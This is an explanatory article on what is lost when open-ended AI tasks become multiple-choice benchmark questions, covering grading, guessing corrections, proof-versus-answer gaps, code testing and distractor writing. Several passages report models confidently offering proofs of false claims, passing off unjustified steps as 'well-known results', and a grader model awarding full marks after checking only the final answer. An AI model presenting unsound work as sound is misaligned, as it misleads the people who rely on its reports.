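# What is lost when open-ended AI tasks are turned into multiple-choice questions for checking

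## Why open-ended answers are turned into options

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and most of what people ask it for has no fixed form, such as an explanation, a proof, a piece of code, or advice about a rash. To find out how well models do such tasks, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with a rule for scoring the replies. Scoring is the hard part, because a benchmark may hold thousands of questions and a person or program has to judge every model's reply to each one. Benchmark makers often get around this by rewriting the task as a multiple-choice question, so that the model chooses from a short list of answers and a simple program checks the choice. This makes checking almost effortless, but it also changes what the model has to do.

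Multiple-choice testing is widespread. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) reports that multiple-choice tasks make up 32% of HELM, a broad academic test suite, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard. People rarely use models this way. From a collection of ChatGPT conversations, the paper estimates that only 7.2% of requests asked the model to evaluate or compare things, the everyday task closest to choosing from a list.

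### What makes a free answer hard to check

The recorded answer to the school science question "Heat, light and sound are all different forms of what?" is "energy". A program that requires an exact match rejects "they are all kinds of energy", while one that only searches for the word accepts "matter, not energy". Mathematics has a milder form of this problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes comparison with a known value as simple but brittle, since a model may solve the problem but write 0.5 where the answer sheet has 1/2. Software can fix much of this because the rules of algebra determine which expressions are equal, but ordinary language has no such rules. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same answer can be paraphrased in too many ways to list efficiently in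 advance.

People can recognize a correct answer when it is worded differently, but grading by hand is slow. Chandak and colleagues spent more than a minute on each model answer, even with the correct answer, web search and a calculator available. One of their two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, has about 12,000 questions from many academic fields. At one minute per answer, grading all of it for the 17 models they compared would take about 3,400 hours, and each new model would add another 200. Checking a long proof or program takes an expert far more than a minute.

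Some questions are hard to check because competent people disagree about the answer. Balepur and colleagues reproduce a commonsense question that asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and making up for the failure. "Relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" are all sensible replies. The question's author recorded "accomplished", but the people who rated the replies for plausibility preferred another. Across questions of this kind, raters preferred an answer marked wrong more than 20% of the time. Turning such questions into multiple choice only settles in advance whose opinion counts, and the disagreement remains.

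### What an option list does

Giving the science question four options, (A) fuel, (B) energy, (C) matter and (D) electricity, removes most of the reading needed to check an answer. Test writers call the question text the stem and the option recorded as correct the key. A distractor is a wrong option written to look plausible. Once the model names a letter, the checking program compares it with the letter of the key. The program needs no knowledge of physics, it gives the same verdict every time, and no one can dispute that verdict over wording. The open-ended version has the same stem but no options, so the model must produce "energy" itself.

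Two other methods keep the question open-ended and use a second language model to grade the reply. In answer matching, the second model is given the stem, the reply and a reference answer, and decides whether the reply means the same as the reference. A judge without a reference is given only the stem and the reply, and has to work out whether the reply is correct. This is much harder than matching, because a matcher often only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit, so it can grade a question it could not have solved.

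Model trainers need quick checks even more than benchmark makers do. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that relies on such checks. The model writes answers, an automatic check accepts or rejects each one, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. The check replaces a reward model, a learned program that estimates how much people would like an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that such rewards tend to be less noisy than human preferences but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Mathematics and code suit the method because a program can often test the result. Some trainers also use multiple-choice questions because a letter is even easier to test.

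The multiple-choice format comes from schools. Frederick Kelly, who had written his dissertation on the unreliability of teachers' marks, published some of the first multiple-choice questions in his Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1915, and the US Army used the format for most of its wartime intelligence test, the Army Alpha (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025, *The History of Educational Measurement*). People complained as the format spread. Many educators regarded points won by guessing as ill-gotten, and thought the scores were too high because pupils did worse on comparable fill-in-the-blank tests (Frary, 1988, *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*).

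### Producing, picking and verifying

The complaint about fill-in-the-blank questions can be stated precisely using notation from Chandak and colleagues. Q is a question, and A is the set of all its correct answers, including every acceptable wording. A model reads Q and writes a reply R, and grading means deciding whether R belongs to A. Comparing strings is enough if A has a single member, but A is usually large and nobody has a list of its members.

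An option list replaces A with a single member of it, the key a, which the question writer places among distractors w₁, w₂, … from outside A. The model reads Q and all the options, and scores a point only if it returns a. This makes grading trivial, but it also puts the correct answer in the model's input.

The scheme also requires the writer to sort the options correctly, with exactly one of them inside A. Banesh Hoffmann, a mathematical physicist, spent years collecting questions where this had gone wrong. One that he printed in *Testing* (1961), taken from a College Board booklet, listed five processes and asked which one is not involved in burning gasoline in a car engine. The intended answer was "conversion of matter to energy". But a student who understands E = mc² knows that the released energy corresponds to a loss of mass, and so finds no correct option. The test's makers replied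 that the loss is about a ten-billionth of the fuel's mass and that the student should have seen that the question assumed classical chemistry. They may be right, but then the question partly measures how well a student can guess the examiner's assumptions. In an open answer, the student could have explained the objection.

A model can be given one of three tasks for Q. Producing means writing some member of A from the stem alone. Picking means finding the one member of A in a list that is known to contain exactly one. Verifying means deciding whether a single proposed answer belongs to A.

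Picking can never be much harder than verifying. Anyone who can verify can also pick, by going down the list and testing each option until one passes. The reverse fails, because a picker relies on the guarantee that a right answer is present, and relies on the particular distractors too. Suppose the stem is 37 × 48 and the options are 1,771, 1,773, 1,776 and 1,779. Since 7 × 8 ends in 6, the answer must end in 6, and the last digit alone finds the key. Someone who knows only that trick cannot verify, because it would also let through 1,786, and cannot produce the answer either. (Options may give the key away in cruder ways, even to a model that has not read the stem.)

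The difficulty of producing an answer is harder to rank. If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also verify a proposed answer by comparing the two. But someone who can only verify answers may have to try one string after another until they find the correct one, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Producing a unique answer is therefore harder than verifying it, provided that P ≠ NP, the standard but unproved assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

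Picking is usually the easiest of the three jobs, but producing gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, and is sometimes the easiest. If |S| is the number of possible replies and |A| the number of correct ones, random guessing takes |S|/|A| attempts on average, so a random guesser asked for an odd number needs about two. For example, anyone asked for two graphs (sets of points with lines joining some of them) that differ in structure can draw one with three lines and one with four. Finding the only such pair in a list of pairs that all look alike could be hard.

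The usual order holds for ordinary test questions. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen models of several sizes on picking, verifying and producing answers, using MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The models did far better at picking than at verifying or producing, where their scores were close. In the verifying task, a model saw the options one at a time and got a question right only if it accepted the correct answer and rejected every wrong one, which takes ten correct verdicts on a ten-option question.

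Comparing a free answer with a reference is not always the best way to grade it. Suppose the task is to draw a graph in which the shortest route between two named points has four steps. A program can check a proposed graph directly by computing the shortest route, which standard algorithms do quickly. To match the graph against a reference, the program would have to decide whether the two are the same apart from the labels on their points, a problem known as graph isomorphism. Chandak and colleagues call that problem NP-hard, but this has not been proved. No polynomial-time algorithm for it is known either, though in practice programs often solve it efficiently. The bigger obstacle is that countless different graphs meet the requirement, so a correct answer will probably match no reference. Two correct programs may likewise share hardly a line, so running them on test inputs is a better check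 of correctness than comparing their text.

### What guessing adds to a score

A picker who knows nothing still scores. Suppose a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses at random among k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is

p + (1 − p)/k.

If a model knows p = 40% of the answers and guesses the rest at random, it scores 55% on average with four options (40% plus a quarter of 60%) and 46% with ten. Individual scores vary around these averages. On a 100-question test with four options, the 60 guesses add 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4, so two equally knowledgeable models can easily finish several points apart.

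Solving the expression for p gives the chance-corrected score:

(k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1).

Random guessing now scores 0 on average and a perfect paper scores 1, while both the 55% and the 46% return to 40%. Schools have long used the same correction in another form. Frary gives it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of choices. A pupil with 25 right and 12 wrong on a five-choice test gets 25 − 12/4 = 22, and omitted questions don't affect the score. If a test taker answers every question, the two formulas agree once the school score is divided by the number of questions.

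If every model answers every question, correcting for guessing stretches the scale but doesn't change the ranking. Its main use is to make scores comparable between tests with different numbers of options. It also assumes that a test taker either knows the answer or has no idea, which is rarely true. A model that knows none of the answers but can always rule out two of four options will get half the questions right on average, for a chance-corrected score of 33%. One that always picks a distractor scores minus 33%. The Educational Testing Service's *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* listed partial knowledge, the ability to eliminate options and habits of favouring certain positions among the things that weaken the mathematical model behind the correction.

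Even a perfect correction for lucky guesses would not remove the difference between recognising an answer and producing it. Frary imagines a list of 1,000 words from which an examiner dictates 100 at random. A pupil who spells 85 correctly can probably spell about 850 of the 1,000. If the examiner instead prints several spellings of each word and asks for the right one, scores will tend to rise, partly through guessing and partly because people recognise spellings they could not have written. No theory predicts the size of that rise, so the examiner has to give the test both ways to measure it.

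## Choosing which part of a proof, program or long answer to ask about

Frary's examiner could offer complete spellings as options because a word is short. A proof, a program or an explanation has many parts, and a question with one correct answer can usually test only one of them. Whoever converts the task has to choose that part before writing the wrong options, and the choice limits what the score can measure.

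### Three examples to convert

The first example is a proof by induction that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4²). A proof by induction shows that a claim holds for the first case, and that if it holds for one case, it also holds for the next.

1. For n = 1 the sum is 1, which equals 1².
2. Suppose the first k odd numbers add up to k².
3. The next odd number is 2k + 1.
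4. Adding it gives k² + 2k + 1, which equals (k + 1)², so the claim also holds for k + 1.
5. The claim therefore holds for every n.

The second is a short Python function meant to return the largest number in a list called xs.

```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

For the list [3, 8, 5], the function correctly returns 8. But `best` starts at 0, so for [-4, -2] the function returns 0, even though the largest number is -2. Starting `best` at the first number in the list, `xs[0]`, fixes the bug.

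The third answers the question "Why is summer warmer than winter?" It reads: "The Earth's axis leans to one side. In June the northern half points toward the Sun, so sunlight strikes the ground there at a steeper angle and heats it more. The days are also longer, so the ground has more time to warm up. In December the opposite happens."

Here are some questions that a benchmark maker could build from each, with the key in brackets where it is short.

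| Form | Odd-number proof | `largest` | Seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the result | What do the first n odd numbers add up to? (n²) | What does `largest([-4, -2])` return? (0) | What makes summer warmer than winter? (the lean of the Earth's axis) |
| Mask a step | k² + ___ = (k + 1)² (2k + 1) | `best = ___` (`xs[0]`) | In June the northern half points ___ the Sun (toward) |
| Pick the valid one | Which of these four proofs is complete? | Which of these four functions works on every non-empty list? | Which of these four explanations is correct? |
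| Locate the error | Which line is the first wrong one? | Which line makes the function fail on negative numbers? | Which sentence is false? |
| Choose the better of two | Which proof is easier to follow? | Which function is easier to maintain? | Which answer would help a ten-year-old more? |

### What a correct choice establishes

A question that asks for the result checks only the end of the argument. Suppose the options for the odd-number question are n², 2n − 1, n² − n + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1. All four equal 1 when n = 1, but when n = 2 the first equals 4 and the others equal 3. A model can therefore find the correct option by adding 1 and 3, without checking the formula for n = 3, let alone proving it for every n.

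The same thing happens with much harder mathematics. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, converted inequality proofs in two ways. A task such as proving that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b can become a bound question, which asks for the largest C that makes a + b ≥ C√(ab) true (the answer is 2). It can also become a relation question, which hides the sign between the two expressions and offers ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above". One of their relation questions takes positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, and compares

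(b + c)/√a + (c + a)/√b + (a + b)/√c with √a + √b + √c + 3.

Setting all three numbers in the inequality to 1 makes both sides 6, which rules out < and >. Setting them to 4, 1 and ¼ makes the left side 14.875 and the right side 6.5, which rules out ≤ and =. That leaves ≥ and "none of the above", and a model that guesses ≥ gets the point. The original proof requires applying a known theorem several times in the right places, but a model can answer the multiple-choice version with two trial calculations and a guess.

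Asking the reader to predict a program's output is the same kind of question applied to code. A correct prediction shows that the reader can follow the code on one input, if the input is well chosen. Anyone can guess what `largest([3, 8, 5])` returns from the function's name. The list `[-4, -2]` is a better choice because a reader going by the name would answer -2, but the code returns 0. Even then, a correct prediction doesn't show that the reader would have thought to try negative numbers or could write the function.

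Asking a model to fill in a masked step tests a local skill. To fill the gap in k² + ___ = (k + 1)², the model only has to expand the square, because the question writer has already chosen induction, the main idea, and put the lines in order. A correct answer also doesn't show that the surrounding argument proves anything. For example, the same step works in a false proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² + 1. If the claim held for k, adding 2k + 1 would give k² + 1 + 2k + 1, which equals (k + 1)² + 1, so it would hold for k + 1 too. The masked term is still 2k + 1. The false proof fails only at line 1, since the first odd number is 1 and the formula gives 2.

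Asking a model to pick the valid proof out of four comes closer to testing whether it can judge a whole argument. One distractor could leave out line 1, another could check only the first ten cases, and a third could assume the formula it is supposed to prove. A model that rejects all three for the right reasons shows some understanding of proof. But it doesn't have to find a proof itself, and it can rely on one of the four being valid, which helps a lot if the other three have obvious faults.

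Comparing also seems to get more out of a model than judging one proof at a time. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard competition problems. On average 26% of its proofs were correct. When o4-mini graded each proof separately and kept the one it rated best, accuracy rose to 36%. When it compared proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, accuracy reached 47%. The proofs and the judge were the same, so a score for picking among proofs probably overstates how well a model can tell whether a single proof is valid. (Turning each option into its own true-or-false statement takes the comparison away.)

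Asking where the error is seems the most demanding of these forms, but experts disagree about the location. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked six annotators to mark the first false step in model-written physics solutions. Any two annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They named exactly the same step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. If a multiple-choice question had offered the step numbers as options, the correct option would have been in doubt in many cases.

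One difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. Yeadon's team looked for false claims and didn't count a missing justification as an error. In a grading prompt from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the error is the first step that is "mathematically incorrect or unjustified". If line 1 is deleted from the odd-number proof, these two rules give different answer keys. The proof has no error under the first rule, since none of the remaining lines is false. Under the second, the error is line 5, because its conclusion now lacks a starting point. Missing material is generally hard to ask about in this format, because an option can only point to something on the page.

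For explanations and advice, where no answer is simply correct, a model is usually asked to choose the better of two full responses. The model can then compare whole responses, including their order, tone and length. Suppose one answer about the seasons mentions only the angle of sunlight, and another adds that summer days are longer. A model that prefers the second has recognised a useful point, but its choice does not show whether it would have thought of day length itself. If neither answer mentions that Australia has summer in December, choosing between them does not reveal the omission.

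### Right answers with faulty proofs

How much these gaps matter depends on how often a model gets the right answer without a sound argument. Sheng and colleagues measured this on 200 new olympiad-level inequalities written by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Of these, 96 were bound questions and 104 were relation questions. One language-model judge checked the final answer. Four others each checked the working for a different kind of flaw: generalising from a few trial numbers, skipping a necessary step, using rounded values where exact ones were needed, and miscalculating. A solution passed only if all five judges accepted it.

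xAI's Grok 3 mini gave the right answer to 71.5% of the problems, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed. Averaged over the models in the study, 43.0% of answers were right and 5.0% of solutions passed. The most common flaw was skipping steps, which occurred in 85.0% of solutions, followed by generalising from trial numbers, which occurred in 59.7%.

The option list did not cause most of this loss. Bound questions have no options, yet models answered more of them correctly (47.4%) than relation questions (39.0%), even though random guessing earns 16.7% on relation questions. The drop from right answers to passing solutions was also larger for bound questions, at 42.9 points against 33.5. Leaving out the argument therefore causes a loss separate from that of adding options, and asking for a short free answer doesn't fix it.

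These pass rates may be too low. The judge for miscalculation agreed with human labels only 71% of the time, and a single mistaken objection from any judge was enough to fail a sound solution. The limit on answer length also lowered some models' scores. OpenAI's o3 passed on 21.0% of the problems under the standard limit and on about 31% under a higher one.

Human graders found a smaller gap between correct answers and valid proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all of whom had competed in the Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, to grade 5,062 proofs by six models. For problems with a known final answer, the judges checked whether solutions with the correct answer also had valid proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be valid, while o3 lost almost 30%. The two models had similar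 final-answer scores, so comparing those scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

Grading errors could account for a good part of the 8% loss, but not for the 30% loss. Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge independently makes a mistake with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which equals 0.904 when p is about 5%.

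The size of the gap also depends on how complete a proof has to be. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading policies that would treat the same proof differently. Under the olympiad policy, a proof fails if it omits a nontrivial argument it needs, even when the final answer is right and the plan is clear. The policy for expert-level mathematics accepts a sketch. It treats an omission as minor if the solution states the needed claim and outlines a coherent way to prove it, unless the grader has verified a reason why that approach fails. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, shows how much the result can depend on the pass threshold. In mathematical analysis, models often averaged about 0.88 out of 1, just under the 0.9 required for a pass. A final-answer question avoids disagreement among graders about completeness only because it doesn't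 check the proof for omissions.

### How the gap looks in 2026

Competition proofs have become much easier for the best models since those studies. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* reported that models with strong final-answer scores did badly on the six proof problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The best model released before that contest scored just below 5%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the MathArena evaluation platform. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 contest. Language models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one.

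Other models from the spring of 2026 still had a gap. The table gives MathArena's scores for five of them on contests that check only a final answer, the USAMO proofs, and a test called BrokenArXiv.

| Model | Final answers | USAMO 2026 proofs | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
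| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |

The top two models ranked in the same order on final answers and on proofs, but Claude Opus 4.6 came third on final answers and last on proofs. Six problems are too few to rank models of similar strength, and the two columns cover different problems, so the table can't show exactly how much is lost by ignoring the proof.

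BrokenArXiv tests whether a model notices when something is wrong with a task. MathArena's researchers took claims from the abstracts of recent papers, changed them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it said that the claim was false or that it couldn't find a proof. Most models usually offered a proof anyway. A model can't make this mistake on a multiple-choice question that is guaranteed to have a correct option.

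Answers and proofs are less closely connected in research mathematics. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) contains 77 problems from working mathematicians, who graded the models' proofs from 0 to 3. Many problems also have follow-up questions with checkable answers. One problem requires a closed formula for the number of certain graphs, and its follow-ups require three of the formula's values. One model found a closed formula and received 3. Another found a formula that required adding up a long sum, and received 2. If both formulas are right, they give the same three values, so the follow-ups can't distinguish them.

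On the 45 problems with both kinds of grade, the correlation between the two grades was 0.51, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they are unrelated. Schmitt's team concluded that final answers are a useful proxy but that human grading adds essential detail. Their graders also found that models tend to make few mistakes and that these are hard to spot. A typical faulty proof contained one unjustified simplification, presented confidently as a "well-known result". Sometimes several models took the same shortcut independently, so their agreement on an answer is weak evidence that any of them has a proof.

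In physics, right answers with faulty working were less common. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard questions. The final answer was right in 154, and 24 of those, about 16%, contained a reasoning error. That figure includes false remarks that nothing else depended on, but excludes steps that merely lacked a justification. For these models and questions, the reasoning behind a right answer usually had no false steps, though it was not always complete.

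Final answers are less informative about whether a model can find a new argument. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of theoretical computer science, took 398 theorems from recent papers and tried to leave the discovery to the model. If a theorem described what "Algorithm 1" achieves, the researchers rewrote it to say that some algorithm achieves this, so the model had to invent the algorithm. They also left out the intermediate results that the papers had proved along the way. Masking a line in the published proofs instead would have given away the discovery that the benchmark was built to test. GPT-5.5, which scores 97% on the final answers of leading school competitions, produced an accepted proof for 18.1% of the theorems within five runs. The best model in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 23.6%. Language models decided which proofs to accept, and one of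 the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. Most of the gap between GPT-5.5's two scores probably comes from research theorems being far harder than school problems, not from how the test is scored.

### Reading code and writing code

The evidence for code comes mostly from studies of people, and it shows that reading and writing code are related but separate skills. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) counts 33 studies that asked participants questions about a program, 26 that had them work out its output and 22 that had them summarise it. Only summarising requires participants to compose anything, and none of the three tasks requires them to write a working program.

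In *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025), students answered questions about programs in Scratch, a beginners' language that uses graphical blocks. They then programmed additional features, which the researchers tested automatically. The number of correct answers had a correlation of 0.467 with the number of tests passed, so differences in the students' answers accounted for about a fifth (0.467² ≈ 0.22) of the variation in their programming results. Limited time probably weakened the correlation, since no student finished all the features.

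People can also write code they don't understand. *AutoMCQ* (2025) cites a programming class of 125 where about a third of students had difficulty explaining their own code. Its tool therefore runs tests on a student's program and then gives the student multiple-choice questions about it. The questions add to the writing task rather than replace it.

AI assistance can widen the gap between the two skills. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) studied programmers who added features to an existing application, and found that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, separated their performance on the task from their understanding of the code. The researchers measured understanding with seven multiple-choice questions and one open question for each feature. One question asked which function the programmer would inspect first if a form failed to reset. This is a sensible question about a large application,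 where finding the right place is much of the work, but a programmer who answers it correctly still hasn't repaired the form.

Writing a program and answering questions about one also give different amounts of information about a failure. *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024) notes that a wrong program may earn some marks for resembling one that works, while an answer about a program's output is usually either right or wrong. The same paper cites evidence that practice in following code improves students' ability to write it, so questions about code are still a useful sign of programming skill. However, classroom correlations can't show how closely the two skills are related in language models.

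### What long answers leave out

The flaw in a longer answer is often an omission. *How Far Are We?* (2026) compares models with human experts on a mathematical modelling contest, where entrants turn a practical problem into mathematics, solve it and write a report. When models scored poorly on the solving stage, the most common reason was that they hadn't verified their solution, which accounted for up to 72% of low-scoring cases for some models. Steps were missing in roughly 30% to 47% of low-scoring cases. In these cases, models had seldom chosen an unsuitable method or failed to offer a solution.

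These models would probably have done well on a multiple-choice question about which method suits the problem, because they chose methods fairly well. They might also have done well on a question about how to verify a solution. Their reports were weak because they didn't do the verification without being asked, and any question that mentions verification removes that difficulty. This is only indirect evidence about converting tasks to multiple choice, since the study didn't test models on the same material in that format. But it suggests that deciding what to include is a large part of writing a long answer.

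### When no conversion is needed

Code often needs no conversion because a computer can run it. To test `largest`, a programmer chooses some inputs, writes down the right outputs and compares them with what the function returns. The model still has to find an approach, write every line and make the lines work together, and the check is as automatic as comparing answer letters. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. The faulty version of `largest` passes every test in which the list contains a positive number, and fails when all the numbers are negative.

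Mathematical proofs can be treated similarly if they are written in a formal language such as Lean, in which a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models are well suited to writing such proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. Nobody has to trust the model, and a proof with a faulty step is rejected even if its conclusion is true.

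Formal proof used to take too much work for most purposes. In CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Language models are reducing that work. The same article describes a tool that uses them to add the logical annotations a verifier needs when it can't finish a proof on its own. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI used Lean to set out its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, also reported proofs checked in Lean.

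A checker still needs the right statement to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers, written for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. With a less famous problem, the person who writes the statement can easily get it wrong. Suppose a programmer specifies only that the result of `largest` must be at least as large as every number in the list. The faulty function meets this requirement, since it returns 0 for [-4, -2] and 0 is larger than both numbers. A checker would rightly accept a proof that the function meets it. The programmer also has to require that the result be in the list.

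Translating ordinary mathematics into formal statements is hard to automate for the same reason. Yang and colleagues tried to translate their 398 theorems into Lean and kept 221 after language models checked the translations for changed meanings and trivially true statements. Writing formal proofs is even harder. When MathArena asked models in early 2026 to prove 41 research-level statements in Lean on a modest budget, the best ones proved 17.1%. A test that accepts only formal proofs may therefore give a low score to a model that can prove the theorems in words.

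Proofs in ordinary language therefore still need a reader. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes paid experts who spent two days at Harvard grading AI solutions to research problems. Some proofs were so close to the borderline that the final scores remained slightly uncertain. Language models can do some of this reading. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models had a correlation with human marks of 0.96 on an easier set of proofs and 0.93 on a harder set, but it still recommends human checks on individual results.

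A model asked to grade an argument may grade only its conclusion. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) includes a case in which a model received a solution with its steps in scrambled order. The model solved the problem itself, found that its final answer matched the solution's, and gave full marks.

Breaking the task into parts can help. *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes models that graded students' induction proofs against a rubric, a list of points that each earn credit. The best models were slightly more accurate on average than the human graders, although graders with more experience of the rubric did better than any model. A rubric for the odd-number proof might give one point for the case n = 1, one for stating the assumption about k and one for the algebra. A student who left out line 1 would lose a point, whereas a question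 about the formula would not have revealed the omission.

Code without tests is hard to check for similar reasons to an informal proof. A reviewer may want to know whether a function is easy to change or whether it belongs in the program at all, and running the code won't settle either question. Explanations are harder still to check because they have no formal language. A grader could give the seasons answer one point for mentioning the angle of sunlight and one for the length of the day. But someone has to choose those criteria in advance, and an answer that corrects the reader's actual misconception, such as that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, may get no credit for doing so.

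## Writing the wrong options

A benchmark maker who has a question and its key still needs distractors. For the question "What makes summer warmer than winter?", the key is "the lean of the Earth's axis". A distractor such as "the colour of the sky" is useless, because anyone can rule it out without knowing why the seasons change. "Longer days" is too close to correct, since longer days do help to warm the ground and a well-informed reader could defend that answer. "The Earth is closer to the Sun in summer" works better for northern readers, because many people believe it but the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter.

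This trade-off affects all the methods below. Making a distractor more tempting usually means making it more similar to the correct answer, and some distractors then turn out to be correct too.

### Borrowed answers and random numbers

The quickest way to produce wrong options is to have a program reuse the answers to other questions. But an answer from a distant topic is easy to rule out, and one from a neighbouring topic may also be correct for the new question.

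*Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which researchers added city names to the options of biology questions. No one who knows biology would hesitate over these options, but when the total rose from four to ten, models lost 9–13% of their original scores, so a score of 80% would have fallen to between 70% and 73%. Absurd options can therefore make a test harder for models without making it a better test of biology.

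For questions with numerical answers, a program can also create wrong options by drawing random numbers near the correct answer. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried this on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*. If the correct answer was n, they drew numbers between 0.5n and 1.5n, or within 20 of n when n was below 40. Scores on this version had an average correlation of 0.705 with scores on the open-ended questions, compared with 0.859 for a version that took its wrong options from models' real mistakes. Squaring these figures suggests that the random-number version accounted for about half of the variation in open-ended scores, and the version built from mistakes for about three quarters. One likely reason is that a model can often reject a random number without solving the problem, for example because the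 answer has to be a multiple of 12.

### Collecting real mistakes

To collect the mistakes, Zhang and Jiang's team had 60 open models solve the GSM8K problems without options. They kept every readable wrong answer, which gave them more than ten distractors for each test problem, and drew three at random to make a four-option question. A model's score varied little across ten versions with different distractors and option orders, with a standard deviation of about one point.

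Answers in MATH, a collection of competition problems, are often algebraic expressions, so an option meant to be wrong is more likely to be correct by accident. For example, a model may write 1/√2 where the key has √2/2. The team used SymPy, a program for algebra, to remove answers that looked different but had the same value. It also dropped questions whose recorded solution gave no single clear answer.

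Whole programs are unwieldy as options, so for code the team asked what a given program returns for a given input. They again used models' wrong answers as distractors, but kept only those that a Python interpreter could evaluate, and removed duplicates. For the call `largest([-4, -2])`, which uses the faulty function from the previous section, the distractors would probably include -2, the answer a model would give if it based its answer on the function's name rather than its code.

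A pool of this kind contains only the mistakes of the models used to build it. Most of these were small open models from 2024 or earlier, and a current model that solves nearly every GSM8K problem may make mistakes that none of them made. The pool can also contain correct answers, because if the answer key is wrong for a problem, the answer from every model that solved it correctly is recorded as a mistake.

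*SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark of 26,529 graduate-level questions, treated a question as suspicious when several strong models chose the same wrong option. Sometimes the answer key was wrong, but often the models seemed to have memorised a wrong explanation from an exercise website. The models' agreement doesn't show which of these happened, so an expert had to review each suspicious question, spending more than half an hour on each one.

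### Asking a language model for plausible errors

Most converters now use a language model to write the distractors. In the simplest version, used in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026), the model receives the stem and the key and must supply a fixed number of "good distractors". In about 0.5% of cases, the model returned the wrong number, repeated a distractor or listed the key as one, and the researchers ran it again. A program can catch these errors more easily than it can catch a distractor that is correct but worded differently from the key.

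Education researchers have tried to make generated distractors more useful for students. *Improving Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions with Overgenerate-and-rank* (2024) has a model write more distractors than the question needs and then ranks them. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) trains the generator on predictions of which options students would choose. Its distractors were closer in wording to human-written ones than GPT-4o's were. However, these methods target students' mistakes, and a language model may make different ones.

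*SuperGPQA* found that even leading models struggled to write distractors for questions such as "Which of these statements is correct?", where each distractor has to be a false statement. The team rewrote such questions in a standard form. The students who did the conversion came from leading Chinese universities, but they were also poor at judging the distractors that models produced.

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, built a more elaborate system called AutoConverter, which turns open-ended questions about images into four-option questions. It uses GPT-4o in several roles:

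1. Five proposers write distractors, each for one kind of error: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data, or bias in the question.
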